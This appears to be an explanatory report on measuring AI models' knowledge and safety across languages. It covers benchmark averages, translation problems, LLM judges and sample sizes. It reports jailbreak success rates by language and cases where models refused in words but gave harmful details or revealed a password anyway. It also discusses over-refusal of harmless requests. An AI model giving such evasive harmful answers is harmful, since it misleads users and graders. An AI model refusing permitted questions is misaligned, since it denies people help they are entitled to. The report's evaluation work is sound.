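| 15 high-resource languages | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| 12 low-resource languages | 83.8% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Average of all 42 | 88.7% | 90.1% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| Average gap to English, in points | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
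| Lowest score | 76.7% (Igbo) | 80.8% (Igbo) | 86.2% (Yoruba) | 82.4% (Yoruba) |
| Widest gap to English, in points | 16.2 | 13.2 | 8.2 | 10.7 |

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Sonnet 4.6 scores 16.2 points lower in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in English. Testers can also report the Igbo score as a percentage of the English score, which is 82.6% in this case.

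Unlike the two previous figures, the error rate shows how much more often an Igbo speaker gets a wrong answer. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 7.1% of the questions in English and 23.3% in Igbo, more than three times as many. This arguably makes the error rate the most useful measure for somebody who relies on the answers.

Guessing also inflates scores in languages a model knows poorly. A model that understood nothing would still get about 25% of four-option questions right. In 2024, Verma and colleagues found several small models scoring at about this level, including one from Meta that averaged 26.4% on MILU. A tester can correct for guessing by subtracting 25 from the score and dividing the result by 75, so that blind guessing scores zero and a perfect score stays at 100%. On this scale, Sonnet 4.6 gets 90.5% in English and 68.9% in Igbo. The gap widens to more than 21 points, and the Igbo score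 drops to 76% of the English score.

A gap can also shrink because the English score is lower. Anthropic reports a smaller average gap on MILU for Sonnet 4.6 (2.3 points) than for Opus 4.6 (2.7 points). But the two models have almost the same average score across the ten Indian languages, about 89.4%. Sonnet's gap is smaller only because it scored slightly lower in English. Developers should therefore always report the scores used to calculate a gap along with the gap itself.

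Average scores for groups of languages depend on how the languages are sorted. Anthropic counts Arabic as high-resource, while the Common Crawl thresholds described earlier would make it medium-resource. Scores also vary widely within the low-resource group. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1% in Nepali, close to its average for the mid-resource languages, and 78.8% in Chichewa, spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. Anthropic found the largest losses in the African languages Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali.

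The lowest-scoring language also differs between models. Both Claude models in the table scored lowest in Igbo, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro scored lowest in Yoruba. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, scored lower in Yoruba (73.2%) than in Igbo (77.9%). A developer that tracks only the weakest language from the last evaluation could miss the current weakest one.

Comparing models on the same test also helps to separate a weak model from a bad translation. Some of the Igbo questions may be mistranslated, which would lower every model's score. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.1% on them, only 6.3 points below its English score. If bad translation were the main cause of Sonnet 4.6's 16.2-point gap, Gemini should have lost about as much, so most of the gap is probably due to the model. To check this, a tester could ask an Igbo speaker to read a hundred questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly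 in English but wrongly in Igbo, and count the mistranslated ones.

Test settings can affect a model's score more than the language does. Recent models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which developers call thinking. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU with thinking at its maximum than with thinking switched off, a bigger difference than the average gap between its scores in English and in other languages. On a sample of English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 tokens of thinking, Sonnet 4.6 used 246 and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. For its comparison, Anthropic ran Gemini at high effort and the OpenAI models at medium, which were those companies' defaults, and ran Sonnet 4.6 at maximum. Gemini's lead may partly reflect its extra thinking. The scores are also a poor guide to how well a model works on a quick setting, especially if thinking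 helps more in some languages than in others.

### Recent scores

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic compares four of its models.

| Model | Global-MMLU, average of 42 languages | MILU, average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

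Progress on MILU has been quick. GPT-4o, the best model Verma and colleagues tested in 2024, averaged about 74%. It scored nearly 12 points lower in Odia than in English, compared with a gap of 3.8 points for Sonnet 4.6. The 2024 models did worse on Indian arts, humanities and law than on science, and the newer averages do not show whether newer models still have this weakness.

The top models now have very similar scores. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 0.4 points on Global-MMLU, where Anthropic ran each model once, and by 0.1 points on MILU, where it averaged five runs. Neither result is good evidence that the newer model is better in languages other than English.

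The September card has no scores from other developers on these two tests. In February, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than every Claude model in the comparison on both, averaging 91.8% on Global-MMLU and 93.2% on MILU. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 90.1% and 89.2%. Anthropic measured these competitors' scores itself. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the figures are a poor guide to which model leads now.

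Which model has the higher average can also depend on the languages a test includes. On MMMLU, which covers 14 languages, Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.5% and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 89.3%. On Global-MMLU, which covers 42, Sonnet 4.6 led by 88.7% to 87.9%. Most of its lead came from low-resource languages, where it was 2.5 points ahead, and MMMLU includes few of those. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a small thinking budget on Global-MMLU, which may have lowered its score.

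Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives newer figures for individual languages, as scores relative to English. The table includes six of the 14 languages on that page.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
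| Arabic | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Spanish scores differ little between the models, but Yoruba scores fall by 11.5 points from the strongest model to the smallest. A test of the flagship model is therefore weak evidence of how the cheaper ones handle a low-resource language. Many people will use a model other than the flagship. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and knowledge work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

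The figures on the Anthropic page also suggest that its Sonnet models have made progress in Yoruba and Swahili. In February, Sonnet 4.6's score in Yoruba was 86.4% of its English score. For Sonnet 5.5, the figure is 93.6%. In Swahili, it rose from 93.6% to 96.9% between the two models. Anthropic said in February that it was working to improve its models in low-resource languages, and these gains are consistent with that work having succeeded. Small differences in how the company ran the two tests could explain some of the change.

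These scores exclude questions that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, which make up at most 1.7% of the questions for any one score. The exclusions hardly matter for Haiku 5.5 in Yoruba, but Fable 5.2's entire shortfall in Yoruba is only 1.5%. Counting every missing question as wrong could change some of the ranking among Fable's languages.

Excluding blocked questions from the scores also hides mistaken refusals that users would notice. Suppose a classifier mistakes harmless exam questions about viruses for dangerous ones more often in Hindi than in English. The Hindi score would not fall, because the blocked questions would not count. A developer could easily publish the number of blocked questions for each language alongside the scores, which would give an early sign of uneven over-refusal.

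### What an average can hide

The September card reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, but it gives no scores for individual languages such as English or Yoruba.

Readers can't tell from a published average of 94.0% across 42 languages whether a model scores 94.0% in every language or 95.9% in 37 of them and 80% in the other five. In those five languages, the uneven model would get one question in five wrong, while the even one would get about one in seventeen wrong.

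It is equally hard to tell which languages improved. The 0.4-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could mean that every language improved by 0.4 points, that one improved by 17 points and the others did not change, or that a few got worse while larger gains in others outweighed the losses.

Fable 5.1's performance probably varies less across languages than the invented model's. Its successor scores at least 98.5% of its own English result in all 14 languages on Anthropic's page, and the two versions are unlikely to differ greatly. But the page omits Igbo, Chichewa, Shona and Somali, which were most of the weakest languages in February. Yoruba is a reasonable stand-in for them, though Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.6 points lower in Igbo than in Yoruba.

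Including the English score in the card would have narrowed the possibilities considerably. For example, if English scored 94.5% and no language did better, the shortfalls of the other 41 languages would total only 21 points. Five weak languages could then trail English by at most about four points each, on average. If the card also gave the lowest score, a reader would have almost everything needed to judge coverage.

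Anthropic's system cards had already stopped reporting scores by language by the middle of the year. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, gives only average accuracy on Global-MMLU, MILU and INCLUDE. Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0% on Global-MMLU, 0.3 points above Sonnet 4.6, and scored 0.3 points below it on MILU. These averages don't show whether the promised work on African languages improved the model's performance. The September card also dropped INCLUDE, the only one of the three tests with native questions in dozens of languages.

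Printing an average is reasonable because a system card already runs to 200 pages and the multilingual results are a minor part of it. Anthropic could also publish the 42 scores in an appendix with very little extra work, since it had to calculate them to get the average.

Weighting also affects a model's average score across languages. A plain average counts Chichewa as much as Chinese, which makes it somewhat more sensitive to neglected languages. If a developer weighted each language by its number of speakers, the African languages would almost disappear from the result, and the model would usually look better. Neither average is useful for comparing ability with refusal rates, which has to be done one language at a time.

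### What multiple-choice scores leave out

A model can score 98.5% in Yoruba without writing any Yoruba. For the Sonnet 4.6 tests, Anthropic asked for answers in a fixed data format. For most of the open models, Verma and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four options as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its choice, instead of asking it to write an answer. These methods measure whether a model can read the question and knows the answer. To explain a laboratory procedure, it must also put steps in order, use the right technical words and state quantities clearly, and it may read a language much better than it writes it.

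Anthropic's advice to developers points to possible problems that its scores do not measure. The company recommends stating which language the model should reply in, because otherwise the model infers it from the conversation. For more fluent text, the company suggests asking the model to write like a native speaker. It also says the model works better with text in a language's usual script than in another alphabet. Many people who type Hindi in Latin letters will therefore get somewhat worse results than the Hindi score implies, but the page does not show how much worse.

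Tests of writing usually depend on an LLM judge, as IndQA does. A judge that is weak in Odia may miss clumsy or wrong Odia, which would make the gap between languages look smaller than it is.

**Long tasks and tools.** Developers increasingly sell models as agents, which use software to carry out work over many steps. Business Today describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. A mistake on an exam question affects only that answer, but the effects of a small weakness in a language can accumulate over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% of the time in Yoruba, and one mistake ruins the task. It would complete 78% of 25-step tasks in English but only 60% in Yoruba. The true difference may be smaller, because real agents can often notice and correct mistakes,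 or larger, if an agent misreads an instruction and does the wrong task from the start.

The September card includes many agent tests but does not break down their results by human language. One is Toolathlon, a set of 108 office, shopping and research tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded 77.8% of the time, in runs of roughly 20 to 26 turns. Another, SWE-bench Multilingual, covers multiple programming languages rather than human languages.

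Agent tests might be easier to extend to new languages than tests of writing. In Toolathlon, a program marks each attempt by checking the resulting files and what changed in the applications. A developer could translate the instructions into Yoruba, have a Yoruba speaker correct them, and leave the rest of the test alone, since the marking would need no Yoruba. The applications would still be in English, but many Yoruba speakers already use software in English.

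**Dialect and mixed language.** Verma and colleagues put the number of dialects in India at around 19,500. MILU tests ten Indian languages in the formal style of exam papers, and Global-MMLU has a single entry for Arabic. IndQA is unusual in including Hinglish, an everyday mix of Hindi and English. A microbiologist in Ibadan who writes Yoruba with English technical terms could find a model better than its Yoruba score suggests, because the hardest words are in English, its strongest language. She could also find it worse, if the model handles the mixture poorly. Scores in Yoruba or English alone can't show which is true, but a tester could rewrite a few hundred biology questions the way she and her colleagues write and run them alongside the originals.

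According to the September card, Claude produces only text, so a voice service built on it needs separate software to turn its answers into speech, and may also use software to transcribe users' questions. Each of these parts works better in some languages than in others. If the transcription software gets one Yoruba word in ten wrong, the model receives a garbled question, and its score on clean written text will overstate how well the service works for the caller.

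## Building and grading safety tests in many languages

In a safety test, the tester sends a model harmful requests. Someone then has to decide whether each answer would have helped a person do harm because, unlike a multiple-choice test, a safety test has no answer key.

The tester writes or adapts the requests, pairs the harmful ones with benign ones, runs them all, grades the answers and reports the results. A mistake at any of these five steps can make one language look safer than another even when the model treats both alike.

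### Where the requests come from

A tester can translate requests from English, adapt them to another country, or collect requests originally written in the target language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used all three methods to build a set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. Five of the languages have plenty of web text (English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech), five have a moderate amount (Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian), and two have little (Malay and Bengali).

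The native part comes largely from forums and social media. The team used two safety classifiers to pick out harmful text, then removed near-duplicates. This filter would miss harmful Bengali that neither classifier recognises. Native speakers and language experts also looked for culturally specific material, which probably made up for some of the loss.

For the adapted part, software or a language model first translated requests from English safety datasets. A model then checked whether each translation was accurate, suited local references and kept the harmful intent, and rewrote the poor ones. The team tested this process on a sample of 500 entries in Bengali and Malay. Plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. A developer that only translates an English test with a language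 model may therefore be testing Bengali with mostly faulty questions.

*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety test set for Kazakhstan, where many people speak both Kazakh and Russian. A Chinese speaker first translated a Chinese safety dataset into English. Eight native speakers of Kazakh and Russian then translated the English into both languages and replaced foreign details with local ones. Daisy and John became Aizhan and Nurlan, and questions about Chinese dynasties became questions about Kazakh history. This produced 2,724 questions in each language. Native speakers also wrote 1,062 new questions about sensitive subjects in Kazakhstan for both languages, and 597 about Russia for the Russian set only.

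AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, is a good example of a set that others translate. Its documentation sets out in detail which answers are acceptable. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) had 400 of its English prompts translated for a test covering ten languages.

| Set | How the makers obtained the requests | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LinguaSafe* | Native web text, translation and adaptation | 12 | 45,000 entries |
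| *Qorǵau* | Adaptation of a Chinese set, plus new local questions | Kazakh and Russian | 8,169 questions |
| AILuminate, as used in the joint exercise | Translation from English | Up to 10 | 400 prompts |

Small shifts in wording during translation can spoil the comparison between languages. In the joint exercise, one English request used "forge" but the Malay version used "menyalin" ("copy"), so the models were asked for something milder in Malay. The translation rules also required personal names to stay in English. As a result, some Farsi requests mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions, and the Canadian institute that graded the Farsi answers could not tell how much this had affected them.

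A harmful request can be harmless in another country, even when it is translated accurately. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poetry. The Canadian institute judged Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright had already expired, so the model had no reason to refuse.

Requests written originally in each language avoid these problems and may be harder for a model to handle. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which naturally occurring text drew more toxic output from models than translated text did. But using native requests means that each language has a different set of questions. On *LinguaSafe*'s vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 28.3 in Hungarian. Some of that spread may come from differences between the questions.

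*Qorǵau* has a milder form of the same problem. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 95.8% of the Kazakh questions and 87.6% of the Russian ones, but only the Russian set includes the 597 questions about Russia. These questions probably explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4o would have had to answer nearly two thirds of them unsafely to account for all of it.

The most practical test set combines a shared set of questions, carefully translated and checked in every language, with separate questions written originally in each language. The translated questions show whether safeguards weaken when the language changes, and the original ones can reveal local harms that an English speaker would not think to test. Reporting a single score for both would lose most of this information.

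### Pairing harmful requests with benign ones

Testers add benign requests that resemble the harmful ones to catch a model that refuses everything. Goloburda and colleagues wrote three versions of each local question: a direct harmful one, an indirect one that looks innocent, and a harmless one that looks alarming. Ning and colleagues rated their entries on four levels of severity, from benign requests that a model is likely to misread as risky up to severe crimes. They checked whether the model refused and, for all but the most severe requests, whether it gave useful guidance.

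The benign requests take as much local knowledge to write as the harmful ones, and some should mix languages, like the Ibadan microbiologist's. *Qorǵau* has 500 questions that mix Kazakh and Russian in one sentence, but all are direct harmful questions, so they can't reveal over-refusal.

Testers can also use benign requests to check whether a model understands the language. Most grading schemes count a nonsensical answer to a harmful request as safe, because it does no harm. In the joint exercise, many Telugu answers passed because they had nothing to do with the request. The Canadian institute noted that "I don't understand the language" would have been the most suitable reply to most Telugu prompts, and that the models hardly ever gave it. If nonsense counts as safe, a model's safety score can fall just because its Telugu improves. Testers can avoid this by recording refusals, safe and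 useful answers, and unusable answers separately.

### Running the test

Settings affect safety tests as they do knowledge tests, and small differences in them are easy to miss. In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), three government institutes ran the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics test. Singapore's institute got 89.9%, while the UK and US institutes got about 95% and 96%. The institutes compared code and found that the gap came from limits on answer length and differences in how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

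Length limits are especially risky in multilingual tests. Models split text in many low-resource languages into more tokens per word than English text, so a token limit that is generous in English may cut off a Telugu answer halfway. If a model tends to open with a warning and then give harmful details, the grader might see only the warning.

Testers also have to decide how to treat answers in the wrong language. In the joint exercise, one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. These answers still count, because a user who can read English would get the same help. But they are weak evidence of how well graders or output classifiers handle Telugu or Cantonese text. The Singapore institute suggested asking in each prompt for a reply in the language of the test. This would test the classifiers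 better, but the results would no longer show what an ordinary user gets.

A model's answers also vary between runs, so a careful tester runs each request several times. The joint exercise published results from a single run, after checks in English and Japanese showed that repeated runs were sufficiently consistent.

### Ways to grade an answer

The simplest grader checks answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it misses refusals worded differently. In the joint exercise, French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi answers tended to avoid a blunt no, which would be impolite. Farsi refusals often started with an explanation, and the LLM judge missed those that didn't open with the refusal itself.

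*LinguaSafe* detects refusals with phrase matching and a small language model, then passes the remaining answers to safety classifiers. *Qorǵau* uses GPT-4o to judge each answer through yes-or-no questions written for each type of risk, such as whether the answer contains misinformation. This makes it easier to see the reason for each verdict. For risks with four to seven questions, the team allowed one to three failures before calling an answer unsafe, and chose these thresholds to match human graders.

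*Qorǵau* used GPT-4o as a judge and also tested it as one of 12 models, so it graded its own answers. It came second in Kazakh. A judge may grade answers in its own style more leniently, so Vij and colleagues used one from a different model family.

Some safety tests don't need a grader. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied whether models agree with users' harmful or mistaken opinions in 38 languages. They wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which one the model gave a higher probability. This meant nobody had to read thousands of answers in languages such as Khmer, although two bilingual volunteers per language checked the translated prompts and prepared replies. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and it shows only which of two prepared replies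 is more probable, not whether the model would have written usable instructions.

### The ten-language joint exercise

The network of government institutes behind the 2024 pilot is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its second exercise, run in the months before February 2025, is the most thorough public attempt to test the whole procedure. Singapore led it, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

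The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They published the results under the names Model A and Model B, without saying which is which. Both models are from 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the findings about translation and grading are less dated.

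A full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, which the report calls jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, using human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then graded the answers in their own languages, and their grade counted when it differed from the third model's.

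On average, people found 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. The acceptance rate was above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B in every language, and rates in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, especially outside English, and those for intellectual property were the strongest in most languages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

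English was not always the safest language. On privacy, Model A scored about 8 points lower in English than in its highest-scoring language, and Model B scored about 14 points lower.

| Language | Disagreement between judge and people | Results for the language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaking worked in 63.7% of cases for one model and 33% for the other, against 26.3% and 23% in English |
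| Telugu | 15.0% | Inconsistent safety; outright refusals rare |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 65% and 67% acceptable on jailbreaking |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable where the English answer was acceptable |
| French | 8.3% | About 1 point from English on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaking attempts worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
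| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models up to 31 points apart |
| Malay | 5% or less | Safeguards generally weaker than in English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No significant difference from English |
| English | 5% or less | Judge and people disagreed most on privacy |

The rows are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the models were safer in Cantonese or Farsi than in Japanese. Neither the Cantonese nor the Farsi set included jailbreaking prompts, the category with the worst results in other languages. The Cantonese set also had only 148 prompts, on privacy and intellectual property.

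Gains and losses can cancel out in an average. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on one set of privacy questions, which offset most of the loss on jailbreaking in the French average.

The judge and people disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. The judge often passed these answers because of the warning. In one French case, a model said it could not reveal a password but revealed it in the same sentence, and the judge ruled that the password was safe. In Cantonese, the judge accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas as long as they did not include detailed steps. In Malay, it missed invented facts.

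In Kiswahili, the judge counted significantly more answers as refusals than people did, and it marked some harmless answers as unsafe. It also missed a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Because the judge was not always too lenient, a single correction for leniency would make the Kiswahili results less accurate.

The French institute found that the judge agreed with people 97% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. Most of the disagreement was instead about whether an answer counted as a refusal, which matters less for safety. Testers should report agreement on acceptability and agreement on refusals separately.

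The human graders were not fully reliable either. Four Korean graders sometimes disagreed significantly, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Farsi and Telugu each had only one grader. According to the Japanese institute, graders could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This probably led some of them to agree with the judge, so the true disagreement between graders and the judge may be higher than the table shows.

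*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the exercise divided the work. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The criticism is fair of the exercise itself, but Singapore has published the prompts and both models are open-weight, so a Kenyan team with enough computing power could repeat the Kiswahili test without asking anyone's permission. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin during the exercise.

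The first round, a pilot in 2024, mostly compared methods, although the US institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, on which Llama did best in English. The third round tested models as agents that use software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on that round's tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it, so these rates can't be compared with those of the second round.

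Grading agents was harder too. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This time, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing people, which may explain some of the increase. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

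### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Two figures describe how well a judge works. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. The harmful rate that a judge reports combines the harmful answers it caught with the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

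A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange this to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 5% of answers as harmful in both English and Bengali. Its specificity is 0.99 in both languages, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in English and 0.50 in Bengali. The true rate is then about 4.3% in English and 8.2% in Bengali. The published table would show the same rate for both languages, although the model gives harmful answers almost twice as often in Bengali.

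A sensitivity of 0.50 is realistic. The Japanese institute published full counts for 400 answers per model to the AILuminate prompts, so readers can calculate the judge's performance.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Unacceptable rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |
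| Unacceptable rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Judge and people agreed on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge never flagged an answer that people had accepted, so its specificity was 100%. Its flags are therefore useful for finding bad answers, but it missed half of them for one model and almost two thirds for the other. The sensitivity of 37% is based on only 30 unacceptable answers, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

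The last two rows show why the agreement rate is a poor measure of a judge. When most answers are harmless, a judge that passed everything would agree with people most of the time. For the second model, it would have agreed on 92.5% of answers while catching none of the harmful ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But a judge with a kappa of 0.52 can still miss most of the harmful answers.

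Most published checks of judges report only these summary figures. Goloburda and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 1,000 answers each in Kazakh and Russian. Agreement was 90.4% in Kazakh (kappa 0.60) and 90.9% in Russian (kappa 0.52). *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual people check 3,000 answers and found an average kappa of 0.64. It attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67.

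These kappas are close to those for the Japanese answers, but the judges may have missed fewer harmful answers here, because their errors could have been mostly false alarms. Misses and false alarms have opposite effects on a safety score, so a tester should publish sensitivity and specificity for each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers who use LLM judges. The first item is whether the judge graded other models' answers or labelled existing text.

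Measuring sensitivity takes planning because harmful answers are rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten of them. Speakers of the language can work more efficiently by reading every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 2,000 Yoruba answers, and speakers confirm that 36 are harmful. They then read 400 of the 1,960 unflagged answers and find four more harmful ones. This suggests that the judge missed about 20 harmful answers in total and that the true rate is about 2.8%, compared with the judge's 2%. The estimate depends heavily on those four answers, so a larger sample would make it more precise.

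The correction becomes unreliable when harmful answers are very rare. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 will flag 1% of the answers from a perfectly safe model, so a developer's claim of a 0.5% harmful rate is credible only if people have read the flagged answers.

### How many requests are enough

A tester who wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers more often in Hausa than in English needs enough requests to separate a real difference from luck. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation of the number of requests needed in each language is:

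n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Distinguishing a harmful-response rate of 2% from one of 5% takes about 585 requests per language, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

By this standard, most multilingual safety tests are small. The full set in the second joint exercise had 699 prompts, which is enough to compare languages overall at these rates but not within a category of 100 prompts. The third round had 156 tasks per language, and Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%.

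A tester needs fewer requests if they use the same ones in both languages and count only the cases where the outcomes differ. In the Korean institute's jailbreaking tests, the outcomes differed in 127 cases. The attempt worked only in Korean in 98 and only in English in 29, a split that would be extremely unlikely by chance. The method requires good translations, since a mistranslated prompt can also produce a different outcome.

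Testing ten different requests is better than running one request ten times. Repeating a request shows how consistently the model responds to it, but not how the model handles other subjects. Testing slight variations of one request has the same limitation. A tester who compares 20 languages with English at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look different by chance, so any surprising result needs a second test with new requests.

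Developers rely on LLM judges partly because human grading takes so long. Testing 20 languages with 585 harmful requests each produces 11,700 answers. At two minutes per answer, people would need 390 hours to read them all once, not counting the answers to benign requests.

### Anthropic's results, and what one average hides

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports tests with harmful and benign requests in the seven languages it had used for Mythos Preview. The requests cover 16 areas of its usage policy. Anthropic tested each model both without added instructions, as software developers access it, and on the claude.ai website, where the company gives it standing instructions called a system prompt.

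| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

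Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless response rate of the five and the fewest over-refusals. According to Anthropic, most of the difference from Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given a higher score, so the figure should not be compared with other developers' results.

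The system prompt cuts the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47% but adds a few over-refusals. The table gives only one figure for all seven languages, so it doesn't show whether the prompt works equally well in each, though English-language readers of the card might be the most likely to assume it does.

If each of the seven languages has equal weight, an average of 94.67% could include a score as low as about 63% in one language, with 100% in the other six, since the shortfalls must add up to 37.3 points. Nothing suggests that any Claude model is this uneven, and Anthropic reported minimal differences between the same seven languages for Mythos Preview in April.

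The higher the average, the less any one language can fall below it. On claude.ai, the lowest possible rate for any one language is about 96.7%. An over-refusal rate of 0% means the model refused no benign requests in any of the seven languages. Adding languages lets a single language fall further below the same average. An average of 99.53% over 42 equally weighted languages would allow a rate of about 80% in one of them.

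Averaging over policy areas causes the same problem. Seven languages and 16 policy areas make 112 combinations. If each combination counted equally, Fable 5.1 could have failed completely in five of them and still achieved its overall result without a system prompt. Anthropic would need about 65,000 harmful requests to detect a difference between 2% and 5% in every combination. It could more easily publish separate results for each language and each policy area, and investigate any combination that looked weak.

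Anthropic's margin of error for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, plus or minus 0.73 points, also applies only to the average. If each language had the same number of requests, the margin for a single language would be about 1.9 points.

The figures leave out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to the finished product. A user of Fable 5.1 may therefore get fewer harmful answers than the table suggests and have more harmless requests blocked. An over-refusal rate of 0% for the model does not measure how often a biology classifier blocks a harmless question in Hindi.

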